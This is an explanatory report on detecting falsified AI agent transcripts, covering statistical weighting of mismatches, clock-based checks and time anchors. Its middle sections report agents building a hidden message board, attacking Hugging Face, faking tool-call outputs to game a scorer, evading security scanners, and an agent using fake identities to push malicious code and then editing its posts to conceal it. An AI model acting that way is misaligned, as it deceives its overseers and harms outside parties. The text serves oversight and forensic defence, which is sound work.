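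Cutting speech from a recording also cuts the hum beneath it, but editing line 400 of a log doesn't affect a single date at the top. *Reasoning about artefact tampering* (Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh, 2026) gives the example of a financial database that numbers its transactions in sequence. Deleting a transaction leaves a gap in the numbers, even if nobody can recover the contents. A forger could close the gap by renumbering every later row, but those rows would then no longer match any receipt that shows an old number. In the same example, somebody had also blanked out the description of one transaction. The row numbers don't show this change because they don't depend on what a row contains.

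Finally, a mismatch is informative only if honest records rarely break the pattern. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how intrusion detectors handle time, cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, of which only about 74 per cent had clocks within ten seconds of a reference. A check that flagged larger errors would have flagged about a quarter of these servers. Even if it also flagged every false record, a false record would be only about four times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. Server clocks are probably more accurate now, but an examiner needs a figure for the machine in question.

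### Candidate traces in agent records

An operating system gives each program it starts a process number, usually in rising order. Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigned to the word fragments it wrote. Anyone with the same model and the preceding text can recompute them approximately.

| Trace | Can a forger produce the right value? | Who else may hold it? | What a local edit disturbs | Honest causes of a mismatch |
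|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock readings | Yes, during the run; later, by fitting them between neighbouring lines | Outside services that log the same events | The order and spacing of nearby lines | Drift, clock corrections, time zones |
| Process numbers | Roughly, from the numbers before and after | The operating system's own log | The order of later numbers | Restarts, numbers that begin again after a maximum |
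| File hashes | Yes, for any file the forger has | Code repositories, backups | Only entries about that file or files that depend on it | Rebuilt files, converted line endings |
| Network logs | In part, but not identifiers that a remote service chooses | The remote service or a gateway | Only steps that used the network | Retries, caching, shared addresses |
| Command durations | Within a plausible range | Usually nobody, sometimes the operating system | The fit with timestamps on either side | Machine load, stored results |
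| Token probabilities | Only with access to the model or a close copy | The model's provider | The probabilities of the model's later text | Different chips, model updates |

No trace meets every criterion. Network logs often have an independent copy, but they cover only part of a run. Token probabilities cover everything the model wrote, but an operator who runs an open-weight model can compute them too. Command durations are easy to guess, but the invented log with the ten-minute test suite still fails because its duration conflicts with its timestamps. Several imperfect traces can therefore be more useful together than any one alone, if a forger has to get each one right separately.

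### Text that software can write at will

Mains hum is a physical signal mixed into the same sound as the voice, and the forger in Chuang and colleagues' experiments could hide one flaw in it only by distorting the planted curve. Most of an agent's log, by contrast, is text. The characters 14:02:15 are the same whether a clock supplied them or a person typed them, and replacing them leaves no sign of the change in the line.

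Mains hum is also continuous, so an examiner can use it to check every moment of a recording. A log has content only where the software wrote an entry. The example log has no entries between 14:02:11 and 14:02:15, and that gap can't contradict a false account of what happened during it. The traces in a log also depend on what a programmer chose to record. If the harness doesn't log process numbers, the examiner has none to compare, whereas a recorder near a mains cable may pick up hum without anyone intending it to.

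A program can generate ten thousand timestamps with realistic spacing as easily as ten, and a language model can write tool output to match. Heinzl and Nissl point out that a forged series of times can remain internally consistent, so checking the timestamps against each other can't show that they are authentic.

Vanini and colleagues cite tests of tools that change file dates. Some tools wrote whole seconds where the system normally stores much finer values, and only one could change all the dates that Windows keeps for a file. An examiner can exploit these faults, but a better tool would not have them.

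It is still hard to fake agreement with something outside the text, such as a reply that a remote service also logged or a calculation that takes real computing time. Digital traces have one advantage over hum, because a file's hash either matches or doesn't, while an audio examiner has to decide whether a correlation of 0.86 is good enough.

### How much a mismatch counts

The likelihood ratio (LR) measures the weight of a mismatch by dividing its frequency in false records by its frequency in honest ones:

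LR = P(mismatch | tampered) / P(mismatch | honest)

The vertical bar means "given that the record is". Suppose that 10 of 1,000 records are false, and that a check flags 90 per cent of the false ones and 2 per cent of the honest ones. The LR is 0.90/0.02, or 45. The check flags 9 false records and about 20 of the 990 honest ones, so a flagged record has a 31 per cent chance of being false. A ratio of 45 sounds close to proof, but honest records outnumber false ones by 99 to 1. In terms of odds:

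odds after the check = LR × odds before = 45 × 1/99 ≈ 0.45

Odds of 0.45 to 1 are the same as a probability of 31 per cent.

A flag is stronger evidence of falsification where falsification is common. METR estimated that over 7 per cent of the transcripts it studied contained tool calls that the agents had faked. If 70 of the 1,000 records were false, the check would flag 63 of them and about 19 genuine ones, so 77 per cent of the flagged records would be false. METR's transcripts came from agents that had taken part in an unauthorised message board, so they are a poor guide to ordinary logs, for which nobody has a good estimate of the base rate.

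Forensic laboratories have rules for keeping the examiner's finding separate from the base rate. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015), in its guideline for evaluative reporting, asks examiners to compare at least two competing accounts of what happened and report how probable the findings are under each. The court judges how probable the accounts themselves are. In the example, the examiner would report 45, and whoever decides the case would supply the one in a hundred. This separation also guards against the common mistake of assuming that 90 per cent of flagged records are false because the check flags 90 per cent of false records.

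ENFSI also gives an illustrative scale for putting ratios into words, in which a ratio between 10 and 100 is "moderate support" and one between 1,000 and 10,000 is "strong support". The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) reports that the institute had used the approach throughout since 2010 and nearly sixty European laboratories were working towards it.

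An examiner should weigh the tampering account against an honest run on the same harness, with all its usual faults. Comparing the record with a faultless run makes every mismatch look damning, and ENFSI warns against choosing accounts to maximise the likelihood ratio.

Experts disagree about where the probabilities should come from. ENFSI prefers published data but accepts an examiner's documented experience if the examiner expresses it as a number. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* rejects personal probabilities and asks for estimates from samples, with a statement of their precision. For agent logs, an examiner can often collect data on honest runs by running the same harness a few hundred times. If 300 independent honest runs produce no mismatch, the true mismatch rate for honest runs is probably below 1 per cent, by a standard rule of thumb. A check that catches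 90 per cent of forgeries would then have a likelihood ratio of at least about 90. The 90 per cent figure is harder to establish, because an experiment measures only how often the check catches the forgers who took part.

### When a second mismatch adds nothing

Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first check's. It would flag about 8.1 of the 9 false records that the first check flagged, but only about 0.4 of the 20 honest ones. A record that fails both checks therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of being false.

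Now suppose that one faulty clock caused both mismatches, making a command seem to finish too quickly and an email seem to leave before the agent had requested it. Any genuine record with the first mismatch would then also have the second, and so would a false record with the same clock fault. The second mismatch therefore adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 31 per cent.

Most real cases probably lie in between. The examiner needs the ratio for the second mismatch among records that already have the first:

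LR₂ = P(second mismatch | first mismatch, tampered) / P(second mismatch | first mismatch, honest)

If half of the honest records that fail the first check also fail the second, this ratio is 0.90/0.50, or 1.8, and the probability rises only to 45 per cent. An examiner should therefore ask whether a single fault could have produced both mismatches before multiplying the two ratios.

Counting mismatches can go wrong for the same reason. Neale and colleagues describe a procedure in which an expert lists features of a normal record, and a program reports tampering if fewer than half are present. This lets people with less experience use the expert's knowledge. But a broken sequence number counts as much as an oddly formatted line, and two features with a common cause count twice. The paper demonstrates the procedure on two constructed examples and leaves measuring error rates to later work.

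### Checks that the forger knows about

Passing a check is also evidence that a record is honest. In the original example, 1 false record and about 970 honest ones pass, so a pass lowers the probability that a record is false from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. This assumes the forgers didn't prepare for the check. If they did, and it catches only two false records in ten, a record that passes still has a 0.8 per cent probability of being false.

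A flag also becomes weaker evidence of forgery. Only 2 of about 22 flagged records (9 per cent) are now forged, because forgers have learned to avoid the alarm while accidental faults still set it off. A published detection rate may therefore stop applying once forgers have read it.

An examiner can make a trace harder to fake by choosing the checks unpredictably. Suppose there are ten possible checks and a forger can satisfy any six of them. A forger who knows which three the examiner will run can prepare for those. If the examiner draws three at random after the forger has committed to six, the chance that the forger prepared for all three is (6 × 5 × 4)/(10 × 9 × 8), or one in six. Running all ten would be better, but some checks, such as repeating a long computation, take too much time or computing power to run on every record.

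The checks have to be drawn after the record is final, since a forger who can still edit the record could change it to pass them. If the operator has the record's digest timestamped before the draw, any later edits made to fit the examiner's questions can be detected.

Choosing checks afterwards can also mislead the examiner, because false alarms add up. Fifty independent checks, each with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, would flag 64 per cent of honest records at least once. Zhao and colleagues, in their work on auditable claims, advise auditors to agree the decision rule with the operator before examining any records. ENFSI likewise asks examiners to assign probabilities to possible findings before they start. An operator who may be the forger should not learn in advance which checks will be run, but the two parties can agree on the full list of possible checks and how to count the results,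 then select from the list later at random.

### Innocent causes and how to test for them

Software produces many mismatches without anybody's intending to deceive. Each common cause leaves other signs that an examiner can look for.

| Cause | What it can look like | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock drift or correction | An event that comes before its cause, or an impossible duration | Compare many events with an outside clock and read the log of clock corrections |
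| Caching (reusing a stored result) | A result that arrives too quickly or has no matching network request | Look for the stored result, then repeat the command with the cache on and off |
| Retries | One request in the agent's log but two at the service | Match request identifiers and check the time-out settings |
| Buffering (holding lines back to write them together) | Lines out of order, or many with the same time | Compare event times with writing times and repeat the run under heavy load |
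| Truncation | Output that stops early, or totals that don't add up | See whether other records stop at the same size limit |

In the example of the ten-minute test suite, a cached result should reappear when the examiner reruns the tests under the same conditions. If the computer instead set its clock back by ten minutes, other programs running at the time should show the same jump. Either finding would make the four-second gap nearly worthless as evidence of tampering.

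When two events are timestamped by different clocks, one certainly came before the other only if the timestamps differ by more than the sum of the clocks' maximum errors, according to Heinzl and Nissl. If the agent's machine is accurate to within two seconds and the mail server to within one, an email that apparently left 2.5 seconds before the agent requested it could be explained by clock error, but a four-second difference would be a contradiction. Clock drift also tends to shift all the entries from a machine by similar amounts, whereas an edit may affect a single line.

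Faults such as buffering usually occur regardless of what a line contains, so they should also cause mismatches in records that nobody had a reason to change. If every mismatch falls on a failed test that somebody wanted to hide, an innocent fault is a less likely explanation. An examiner should decide which lines a forger would gain from changing before looking at where the mismatches are, because it is easy to find a motive afterwards.

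Gaps are particularly weak evidence. METR found that most of its transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, apparently in part because the containers (the agents' isolated environments) had been resetting. Suppose half of the transcripts had gaps, 7 per cent contained faked tool calls, and every transcript with faked calls had a gap. Then about 46 per cent of the transcripts without faked calls would also have gaps, and the likelihood ratio of a gap would be only about 2.

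A missing second record calls for similar caution. In one of Zhao and colleagues' constructed cases, an agent's email has no matching approval, but the firm lost that hour of the approval log when it moved its storage. An approval may have existed, so they treat the email as undecidable and the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

The reported mismatch may also be an error. METR relied on AI agents to analyse its transcripts, and one of them reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Somebody should confirm the mismatch in the original files before considering its causes.

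An examiner who confirms that a computer's clock was wrong still has to find out why. Heinzl and Nissl note that attackers can shift the clock by interfering with the service that sets it, without controlling the computer itself.

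## When AI agents have falsified their own records

Most of the false logs described so far were invented or came from experiments. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI falsified parts of their own transcripts during a real test, and METR later examined about 1,300 of the test's transcripts. The agents hoped to deceive an automated scorer that they believed would read the transcripts, but as far as METR could tell, it never read them.

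### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can attack software. Each agent gets a target program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be attacked in the intended way, so OpenAI had unintentionally set many agents an impossible task.

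The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server. On 8 July some of them found a way to leave each other messages there. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents that used this message board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

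OpenAI responded slowly even though its records were accurate. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual traffic on 27 June. Staff correctly traced it to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, after agent activity had overloaded it, and resumed testing on 7 July. It did not detect suspicious activity again until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

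### What the agents wanted to change

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check the transcript to see whether an agent had obtained its flag through the intended weakness. They called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript already contained the flag. Even if that agent later staged a convincing attack, they expected the scorer to find the flag's earlier appearance and disqualify the agent.

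They therefore needed a transcript that showed a legitimate attack, and many of them also needed to remove existing evidence. METR sorts their ideas by which of these two problems each could solve.

| What to change | Could it make the flag look earned? | Could it hide an earlier sight of the flag? | What METR found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target program | Yes | No | Agents built easier versions, but METR never saw the system use one |
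| New transcript entries | Yes | No | Successes on a small scale |
| Earlier transcript entries | Yes | Yes | No successful edit |
| The scorer | Yes | Yes | Agents learned part of the command that ran it, but found no general way to fool it |

All this work was unnecessary because, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not turned on any check of how an agent got its flag. An agent could have submitted the flag it had worked out and passed.

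### How many transcripts contained false entries

At least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. METR thinks this is an underestimate, because the AI model that searched the transcripts applied the definition narrowly. Earlier estimates were around 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

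Far fewer agents succeeded. METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in 96 transcripts, a little over 7 per cent. In these, the agent had interfered with the system that carried out its commands, so the command or result in the transcript differed from what had really happened. At least a dozen agents helped develop the techniques, and others copied them from the message board. By the end of 9 July, about a day after the board began, at least 30 agents had successfully used one of the techniques.

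The 7 per cent figure applies only to agents that had found the message board, where the techniques were available. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If none of the others falsified anything, the overall rate was below 1 per cent, but nobody has published a search of the other transcripts.

Every successful case METR found was a small, obvious test of the technique, such as a simple command followed by output it could not have produced. METR also looked for subtler falsifications and for agents that had falsified many tool calls to achieve some further goal, but found neither. It found no transcript in which an agent had used the technique to stage the legitimate-looking attack meant to convince the scorer.

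METR also found no successful edit of an earlier entry. Agents often edited or deleted log files they could reach on their own machines, but these changes did not affect the transcripts METR used, which OpenAI's system recorded by a different route. The agents usually understood this. One noted in its reasoning that it could change the automatic log, but that the log was "Not source of truth". Some poisoned agents deleted the local files anyway, in case it helped.

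The separate route protected the transcripts from later edits, but not from results that an agent had falsified before the recorder received them.

### Omissions by accident and on purpose

Some agents looked for a way to erase part of the transcript. The test system occasionally reset an agent's container (its isolated environment) to an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent activity from both the transcript and the agent's memory. One poisoned agent reasoned that a deliberate reset might leave it with a clean transcript.

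Triggering a reset proved difficult and risky. In one early attempt, an agent told the others about an experiment but never reported back, and its transcript ends soon afterwards. METR saw no agent trigger a reset deliberately, though it found weak circumstantial evidence that some resets resulted from agents' experiments with falsifying tool calls.

METR estimates that resets removed from the record 3 to 4 per cent of what these agents did after finding the message board, so a deliberate omission would have been hard to tell from the accidental ones. A successful deliberate reset would also have removed some of the evidence of intent, although any messages the agent had posted would have stayed on the board.

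### Impersonation on the message board

The agents also had trouble trusting their shared records. Anyone could post to the message board under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began signing their messages. At least 19 published a public key, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day.

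The signatures showed that the same keyholder had written a series of messages, but nothing outside the board established who had the right to a name. The signatures also protected only readers who checked them. METR describes one agent that considered in its reasoning whether to verify a signature, then seems to have acted on the message without doing so.

### How far to trust the figures

METR's staff could not read 1,300 transcripts themselves, since many ran to millions of tokens. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour, rate what they found and write up the most important cases. METR then checked some of this work by hand.

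An earlier search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, and METR discovered them only in follow-up analysis. The later search, designed to find tampering, still missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. METR therefore expects the true number to be somewhat higher than 96. It attributes most of the misses to the complexity of the falsification, much of which took place in background processes that were hard for the searching model to follow.

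The searching model also powered some of the agents under investigation. METR noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the searching model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule it out and doubted that METR would have noticed a lie.

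Good falsification might leave no evidence in the transcript. METR argues that the crude tests it saw are far from tampering that erases its own evidence, so if agents had managed the latter, some cases of middling quality should have turned up too. It also saw no messages on the board announcing such a success, though it did not search for them thoroughly.

This argument is reasonable for these agents during these few days, because they openly shared and tested their discoveries. It would be much weaker for an agent that worked alone and had no reason to share what it found. It also covers only the period METR studied, which ended on 13 July. OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of its systems after that date, and METR says they could have succeeded in editing transcripts then.

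### Why the agents' reasoning gave them away

The July falsifications changed the output before the agents saw it, which usually leaves few contradictions in a transcript. The agents received the same false output that the transcript recorded, and the technique did not separately show them the true output.

But these agents knew what they had done, and their transcripts included their written reasoning. An agent would prepare the falsification, run a harmless-looking command, and then remark excitedly that the falsification had worked. The transcripts also showed the preparations, because an agent had to use ordinary tool calls to set up the falsification of later ones. An examiner who had only a list of commands and results would still have seen these preparations, but not the agent's remarks.

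The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning. One guessed that its thoughts might not be logged. METR searched for agents planning to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about what they write in their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on it.

This protection may not last. It works only if the model writes down its plans, the developer keeps the text, and investigators can read it. Outside customers often receive transcripts without the full reasoning, so they would have found these 96 cases much harder to investigate than METR did.

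### Other real cases

The British institute AISI found a different kind of falsification in its testing later the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which AISI deliberately gave seven models internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most as part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

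That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

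The agent had rewritten a public record on someone else's website by editing its own post, as ordinary users can. AISI does not report any change to the agent's transcript. AISI's security team first noticed a problem when an alert showed data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed the transcripts and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The network monitoring was part of general security and separate from the challenge, so it gave AISI evidence that did not depend on the agent's own account.

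METR reported an earlier case in May 2026, from a study of how AI agents behave inside the companies that develop them. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an agent running on an internal OpenAI model added code to erase evidence of how it had obtained its result. This case resembles the July incident more than AISI's, because the agent was hiding a forbidden shortcut in work that somebody would assess.

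These events are real but very few, and investigators found them because something revealed the falsification. They show that agents can falsify records without anyone asking them to, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Evidence from simulations

After its incident, AISI rebuilt the challenge as a simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, giving invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Results for other developers' models were similar but weaker.

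Nobody falsified a log in these experiments, but the findings affect how an examiner should read one, because a complete and unaltered record of a model's written reasoning can still give a poor account of why the model acted. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a set of Anthropic case studies of several companies' models, describes four kinds of failure in models acting as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. Mislabelling is the closest of these to falsifying a record. The paper updates work from 2025 in which models in experimental scenarios blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Scenarios designed to tempt a model are good evidence that it can behave in a certain way, but they don't reliably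 indicate how often it will.

### Score, obstacle or concealment from people

An agent might falsify a record to earn a higher score, to get past something that blocks its next step, or to keep people from learning what it has done. The motive affects which lines are likely to be false. An agent that wants a higher score has reason to alter the entries a scorer reads, and may leave incriminating material everywhere else.

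The evidence clearly indicates that agents in the July incident manipulated their transcripts because of the score. In every case METR saw, the agent's stated reasoning concerned the automated scorer, not human readers. Interest in the scorer also drove the wider attack on Hugging Face. METR had an AI model classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and the model classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

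However, agents didn't always act to improve their own scores. The early experiments with tool calls were risky for the agents that ran them, and several seem to have crashed their containers or lost the ability to run commands. Agents elsewhere on the board knowingly gave up their own chance of success to get information for the rest, and described this in their reasoning as helping their peers. So an examiner who considers only what an agent stood to gain from a false entry might overlook one that helped other agents.

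The agents also reasoned very often about getting past automated security checks, at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR found these efforts short-sighted. For instance, an agent would disguise a file because a scanner had just rejected it, then go back to what it had been doing. It was trying to remove an obstacle and showed little interest in what a later investigator might conclude from the traces.

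Reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak in these transcripts. The strongest examples concerned outsiders, such as the malicious code that an agent submitted to Hugging Face under a bland description. METR's investigators got the same impression from OpenAI's researchers. However, METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, and none of them alerted anyone.

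AISI's case is the best evidence of an agent hiding something from a person, because the agent edited its posts after a human challenged it. But the reviewers were blocking the agent from its goal, so this too was a way of getting past an obstacle. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, and says it cannot tell when the agent realized it was dealing with real people. In some runs, an error in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, a situation much like the impossible targets in ExploitGym. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the error doesn't fully explain their behavior.

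The cases suggest that agents falsified records to complete or pass a task, and did so to deceive whatever program or person they thought would stop them. There is little evidence of a more general wish to escape human oversight. METR's May report also does not conclude that agents have coherent long-term goals, as secureainow notes in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

Most of this evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, and the findings of Järviniemi and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. The conclusion about the scorer is fairly safe because it fits what the agents did. They spent days on techniques that would have been useless against a human who could read their reasoning. The conclusion that they almost never planned to deceive people is less certain, since a model could have that aim without writing it down.

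### When more audits produce more concealment

The agents at OpenAI falsified their records because they expected somebody to check how they got the flag. If they had believed that the scorer looked only at the flag, they could have submitted it at once, and their transcripts would have shown how they got it. The economists Gans and Holden model this side effect of oversight in an October 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). In their model, more frequent audits deter some violations but make the rest more likely to be concealed.

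A small invented model shows how that can happen. Suppose that breaking a rule gains an agent g, that an auditor examines a share a of all runs, and that a caught agent loses L. Concealment costs c in effort and defeats a share s of the audits. The agent expects

g − aL from an open violation, and

g − c − a(1 − s)L from a concealed one.

An honest run has a payoff of zero. An agent that breaks the rule does better by concealing the violation whenever asL is greater than c, so raising the audit rate a eventually makes concealment worthwhile.

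Suppose ten agents would gain 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 from breaking the rule, with L = 10 and c = 2.

| Share of runs audited | Share of audits that concealment defeats | Agents that break the rule | Do they conceal it? | Expected number caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 8 | No | 1.6 |
| 60% | 80% | 7 | Yes | 0.84 |
| 60% | 20% | 4 | No | 2.4 |

Tripling the audits deters only one of the eight agents. The other seven begin to conceal their violations, and the number caught falls by about half. This drop would make the policy look very effective to an auditor who judged it by the number of violations found.

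In the third line, the audit rate stays at the higher level, but the audits are harder to fool. Concealment is then no longer worthwhile, so three more agents stop breaking the rule, and the four that still break it do so openly. A consistency check could have this effect if it detects false records that an ordinary reader would accept. But it would have to work even when the writers of the records know about it, because s measures how often concealment succeeds against the audit actually in use.

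Real agents may not weigh risks and benefits like this, but training could have a similar effect if it penalises the violations that a checker detects and rewards those it misses. In the July incident, the agents acted on their belief about an audit, even though no audit took place. At least one agent also expressed the kind of doubt that audits are supposed to create. It considered removing the flag from its transcript, wondered whether that was ethical, and noted that an edit would probably be detectable.

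### How well current agents conceal

Rein (2026), of METR, writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems "still seem relatively bad at concealing their misbehavior" from human reviewers. Rein bases this judgment on recent incidents, including the one at OpenAI, which left a lot of evidence in reasoning, logs and other monitoring data.

The 96 transcripts fit that judgement. Known incidents show that some agents conceal tampering badly, but they can't be used to estimate how many conceal it well, because a well-concealed incident would not be among them. This selection effect affects METR's transcripts less than most evidence, because OpenAI selected most of them by whether an agent had used the message board, not by whether anyone had caught it tampering.

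Rein does not rely on agents concealing their tampering poorly. Rein recommends that developers treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record and display them as they would other security-critical systems. The July agents had interfered with the system that carried out their commands, but METR found no sign that they had altered what the recorder had already stored.

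AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports, based on pre-release model tests, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. METR recognised the July falsifications partly because agents had written about them in their reasoning. If later models write less of this down, examiners will have to rely more on evidence that the agent did not produce.

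## Dating recorded events from clocks and random values

An agent's record usually contains many clock readings besides the timestamps the harness adds to each line. An agent may run the date command to name a backup file. Web servers include the current time in a header of nearly every reply. A file listing shows when each file last changed. A website's security certificate has an issue date, so a record that contains the certificate can't be older than that date. In most of these cases, the agent requested something else and the output happened to include a time. An examiner can use these readings to work out when each step of a run happened, and sometimes to find steps that can't have happened as recorded.

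### Rules for clock readings

A cause comes before its effect, so a command can't produce output before the agent has requested it. When one program writes lines in sequence, their times stay the same or increase. A command that reports a running time of ten minutes needs at least ten minutes between its request and its result. And two clocks that both run normally differ by a nearly constant amount. If S_k is the harness's time for line k, and E_k is the time in a web server's reply on that line, the offset

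o_k = E_k − S_k

should hardly change from line to line. A computer clock that runs 40 parts per million slow loses about three and a half seconds a day, so a jump of ten minutes between two lines needs another explanation.

The log in which a ten-minute test run starts at 14:02:11 and takes only four seconds breaks the rule about durations. Other clock readings could help explain why. Suppose the agent then downloads a package on a line stamped 14:03:00. If the computer's clock went back ten minutes during the tests, the server's reply is stamped about 14:13:00, and the offset between the two clocks has jumped from zero to ten minutes. A file that the tests wrote just before the change might be stamped 14:06, which is later than the 14:03 line that lists it. If somebody invented the result, the server's reply is stamped 14:03:00 and the offset hasn't changed. The offset also stays the same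 if the test program replayed a stored result, so a reply stamped 14:03:00 can rule out a clock fault but doesn't show that anybody lied.

One of the July transcripts contains an impossible duration. The agent had set up a false result for a command that should have printed a word and then paused. According to METR, the false output came back instantly because the real command never ran, and the agent noted in its reasoning that the pause was missing. A harness that timed every tool call would have recorded the short duration, but METR's transcripts did not include such times.

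### How METR dated the July transcripts

The transcripts gave METR approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct them. METR wanted them so it could put events from over a thousand runs in order, for example to see which agent had first developed a technique. It had an AI model look for tool results that happened to show an agent the real time, such as the output of a date command or the header of a fresh web reply. The model then wrote a program to extract them all, and METR spot-checked the results.

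Some dates in a transcript may come from file names or old web pages rather than a clock. The program therefore accepted a date only if it appeared in a relevant command's own result. It discarded dates that conflicted with the run's start and end times or with the order of the transcript. For the early parts of some transcripts, METR also used the creation time of the agent's first post on the message board, if the model could match the post to the command that created it.

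For an action between two readings, METR assumed that every message took the same amount of time. If the clock read t₁ at message n₁ and t₂ at message n₂, the estimate for message n is

t(n) = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (n − n₁)/(n₂ − n₁)

In an invented example, the clock read 14:00:00 at message 40 and 14:10:00 at message 60. Spacing the messages evenly gives an estimate of 14:02:30 for message 45. But if message 41 started a command that ran for eight minutes, message 45 came at about 14:08:25, and the estimate is almost six minutes early.

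To date events before the first reading or after the last, METR extended the line from nearby readings if at least four of them fitted a straight line well. Otherwise, it interpolated to the run's approximate start or end time. It also adjusted the method for container resets, but OpenAI redacted the details.

To measure the errors, METR hid one clock reading at a time and estimated it from the readings around it. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds. Nine in ten errors were below about a minute, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours and the fifth largest about 20 minutes. METR points out that these tests understate the errors for ordinary actions because clock readings come in clusters. A hidden reading usually has another one close by, while an ordinary action may be far from any. METR expects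 some estimates to be hours out where readings are sparse or near the start or end of a transcript.

Hiding readings also can't detect a clock that is consistently wrong. If a container's clock ran an hour fast throughout, every reading would still fit its neighbours. To test for this, METR needed correct times from outside the transcripts, and OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions. Ten of these were clock readings, which were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten were actions between readings, and METR's estimates for them were accurate to within a few minutes. These results are encouraging, but ten estimates are too few to rule out that as many as a quarter of all estimates are worse.

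At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent whose technique spread, but METR acknowledges that its timestamps may have put them in the wrong order. The timestamps also placed one apparent falsification before the message board existed. METR thinks that either the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the agent hadn't tampered with anything.

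### Which edits the errors could reveal

METR was dating actions, not testing for tampering, and it discarded readings that conflicted with the order of the transcript. An examiner looking for tampering would want to see those readings first. The errors still give a rough idea of what a tampering test could detect.

Suppose a transcript has a clock reading every ten messages, and the readings are two minutes apart. A forger makes one change just after a reading. The examiner hides that reading and estimates it from the readings before and after it. In the last row, the forger changes the reading itself.

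| Change | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Rewrite "3 failed" as "all passed" | None |
| Add five invented lines without a clock reading | 24 seconds |
| Delete five lines, covering one minute | 40 seconds |
| Delete 100 lines, covering twenty minutes | 10 minutes |
| Move the reading by an hour | 1 hour |

The second and third errors would not stand out from the ordinary ones, since half of METR's estimates were off by more than about 12 seconds and a tenth by more than about a minute. The rewrite leaves no error. An hour's shift is easy to detect, but it would not help a forger hide a failed test.

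A large deletion can produce an error of ten minutes, which is rare in a stretch with many readings, but a single twenty-minute command or a container reset would produce the same pattern. In METR's tests, 0.2 per cent of errors were above five minutes. That was about 280 readings, roughly one for every five transcripts, and an examiner would have to look into each of them. The check is most useful when the harness also records how long each command took, because a long gap with no long command in it is harder to explain innocently.

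### Time anchors

Police examiners have a similar problem with suspects who set a computer's clock back before creating a document. *A correlation method for establishing provenance of timestamps in digital evidence* (Schatz, Mohay and Clark, 2006) showed that an examiner can reconstruct roughly how a computer's clock behaved by comparing its browser records with another source of timestamps.

*Was the clock correct?* (Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "time anchor" for any item that has both a time from the local clock and one from a reliable outside source. For example, a browser's stored copy of a web page is kept with the time the browser last used it and the server's date header. The difference between the two times gives the local clock's error at that moment.

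The researchers did the same browsing on two identical Windows machines, after setting one machine's clock back by about 2 hours and 55 minutes. Google and Microsoft's Outlook site both put the time into some of their web addresses, and the browser's history stored these addresses next to the local time. On the machine with the wrong clock, the history included these entries:

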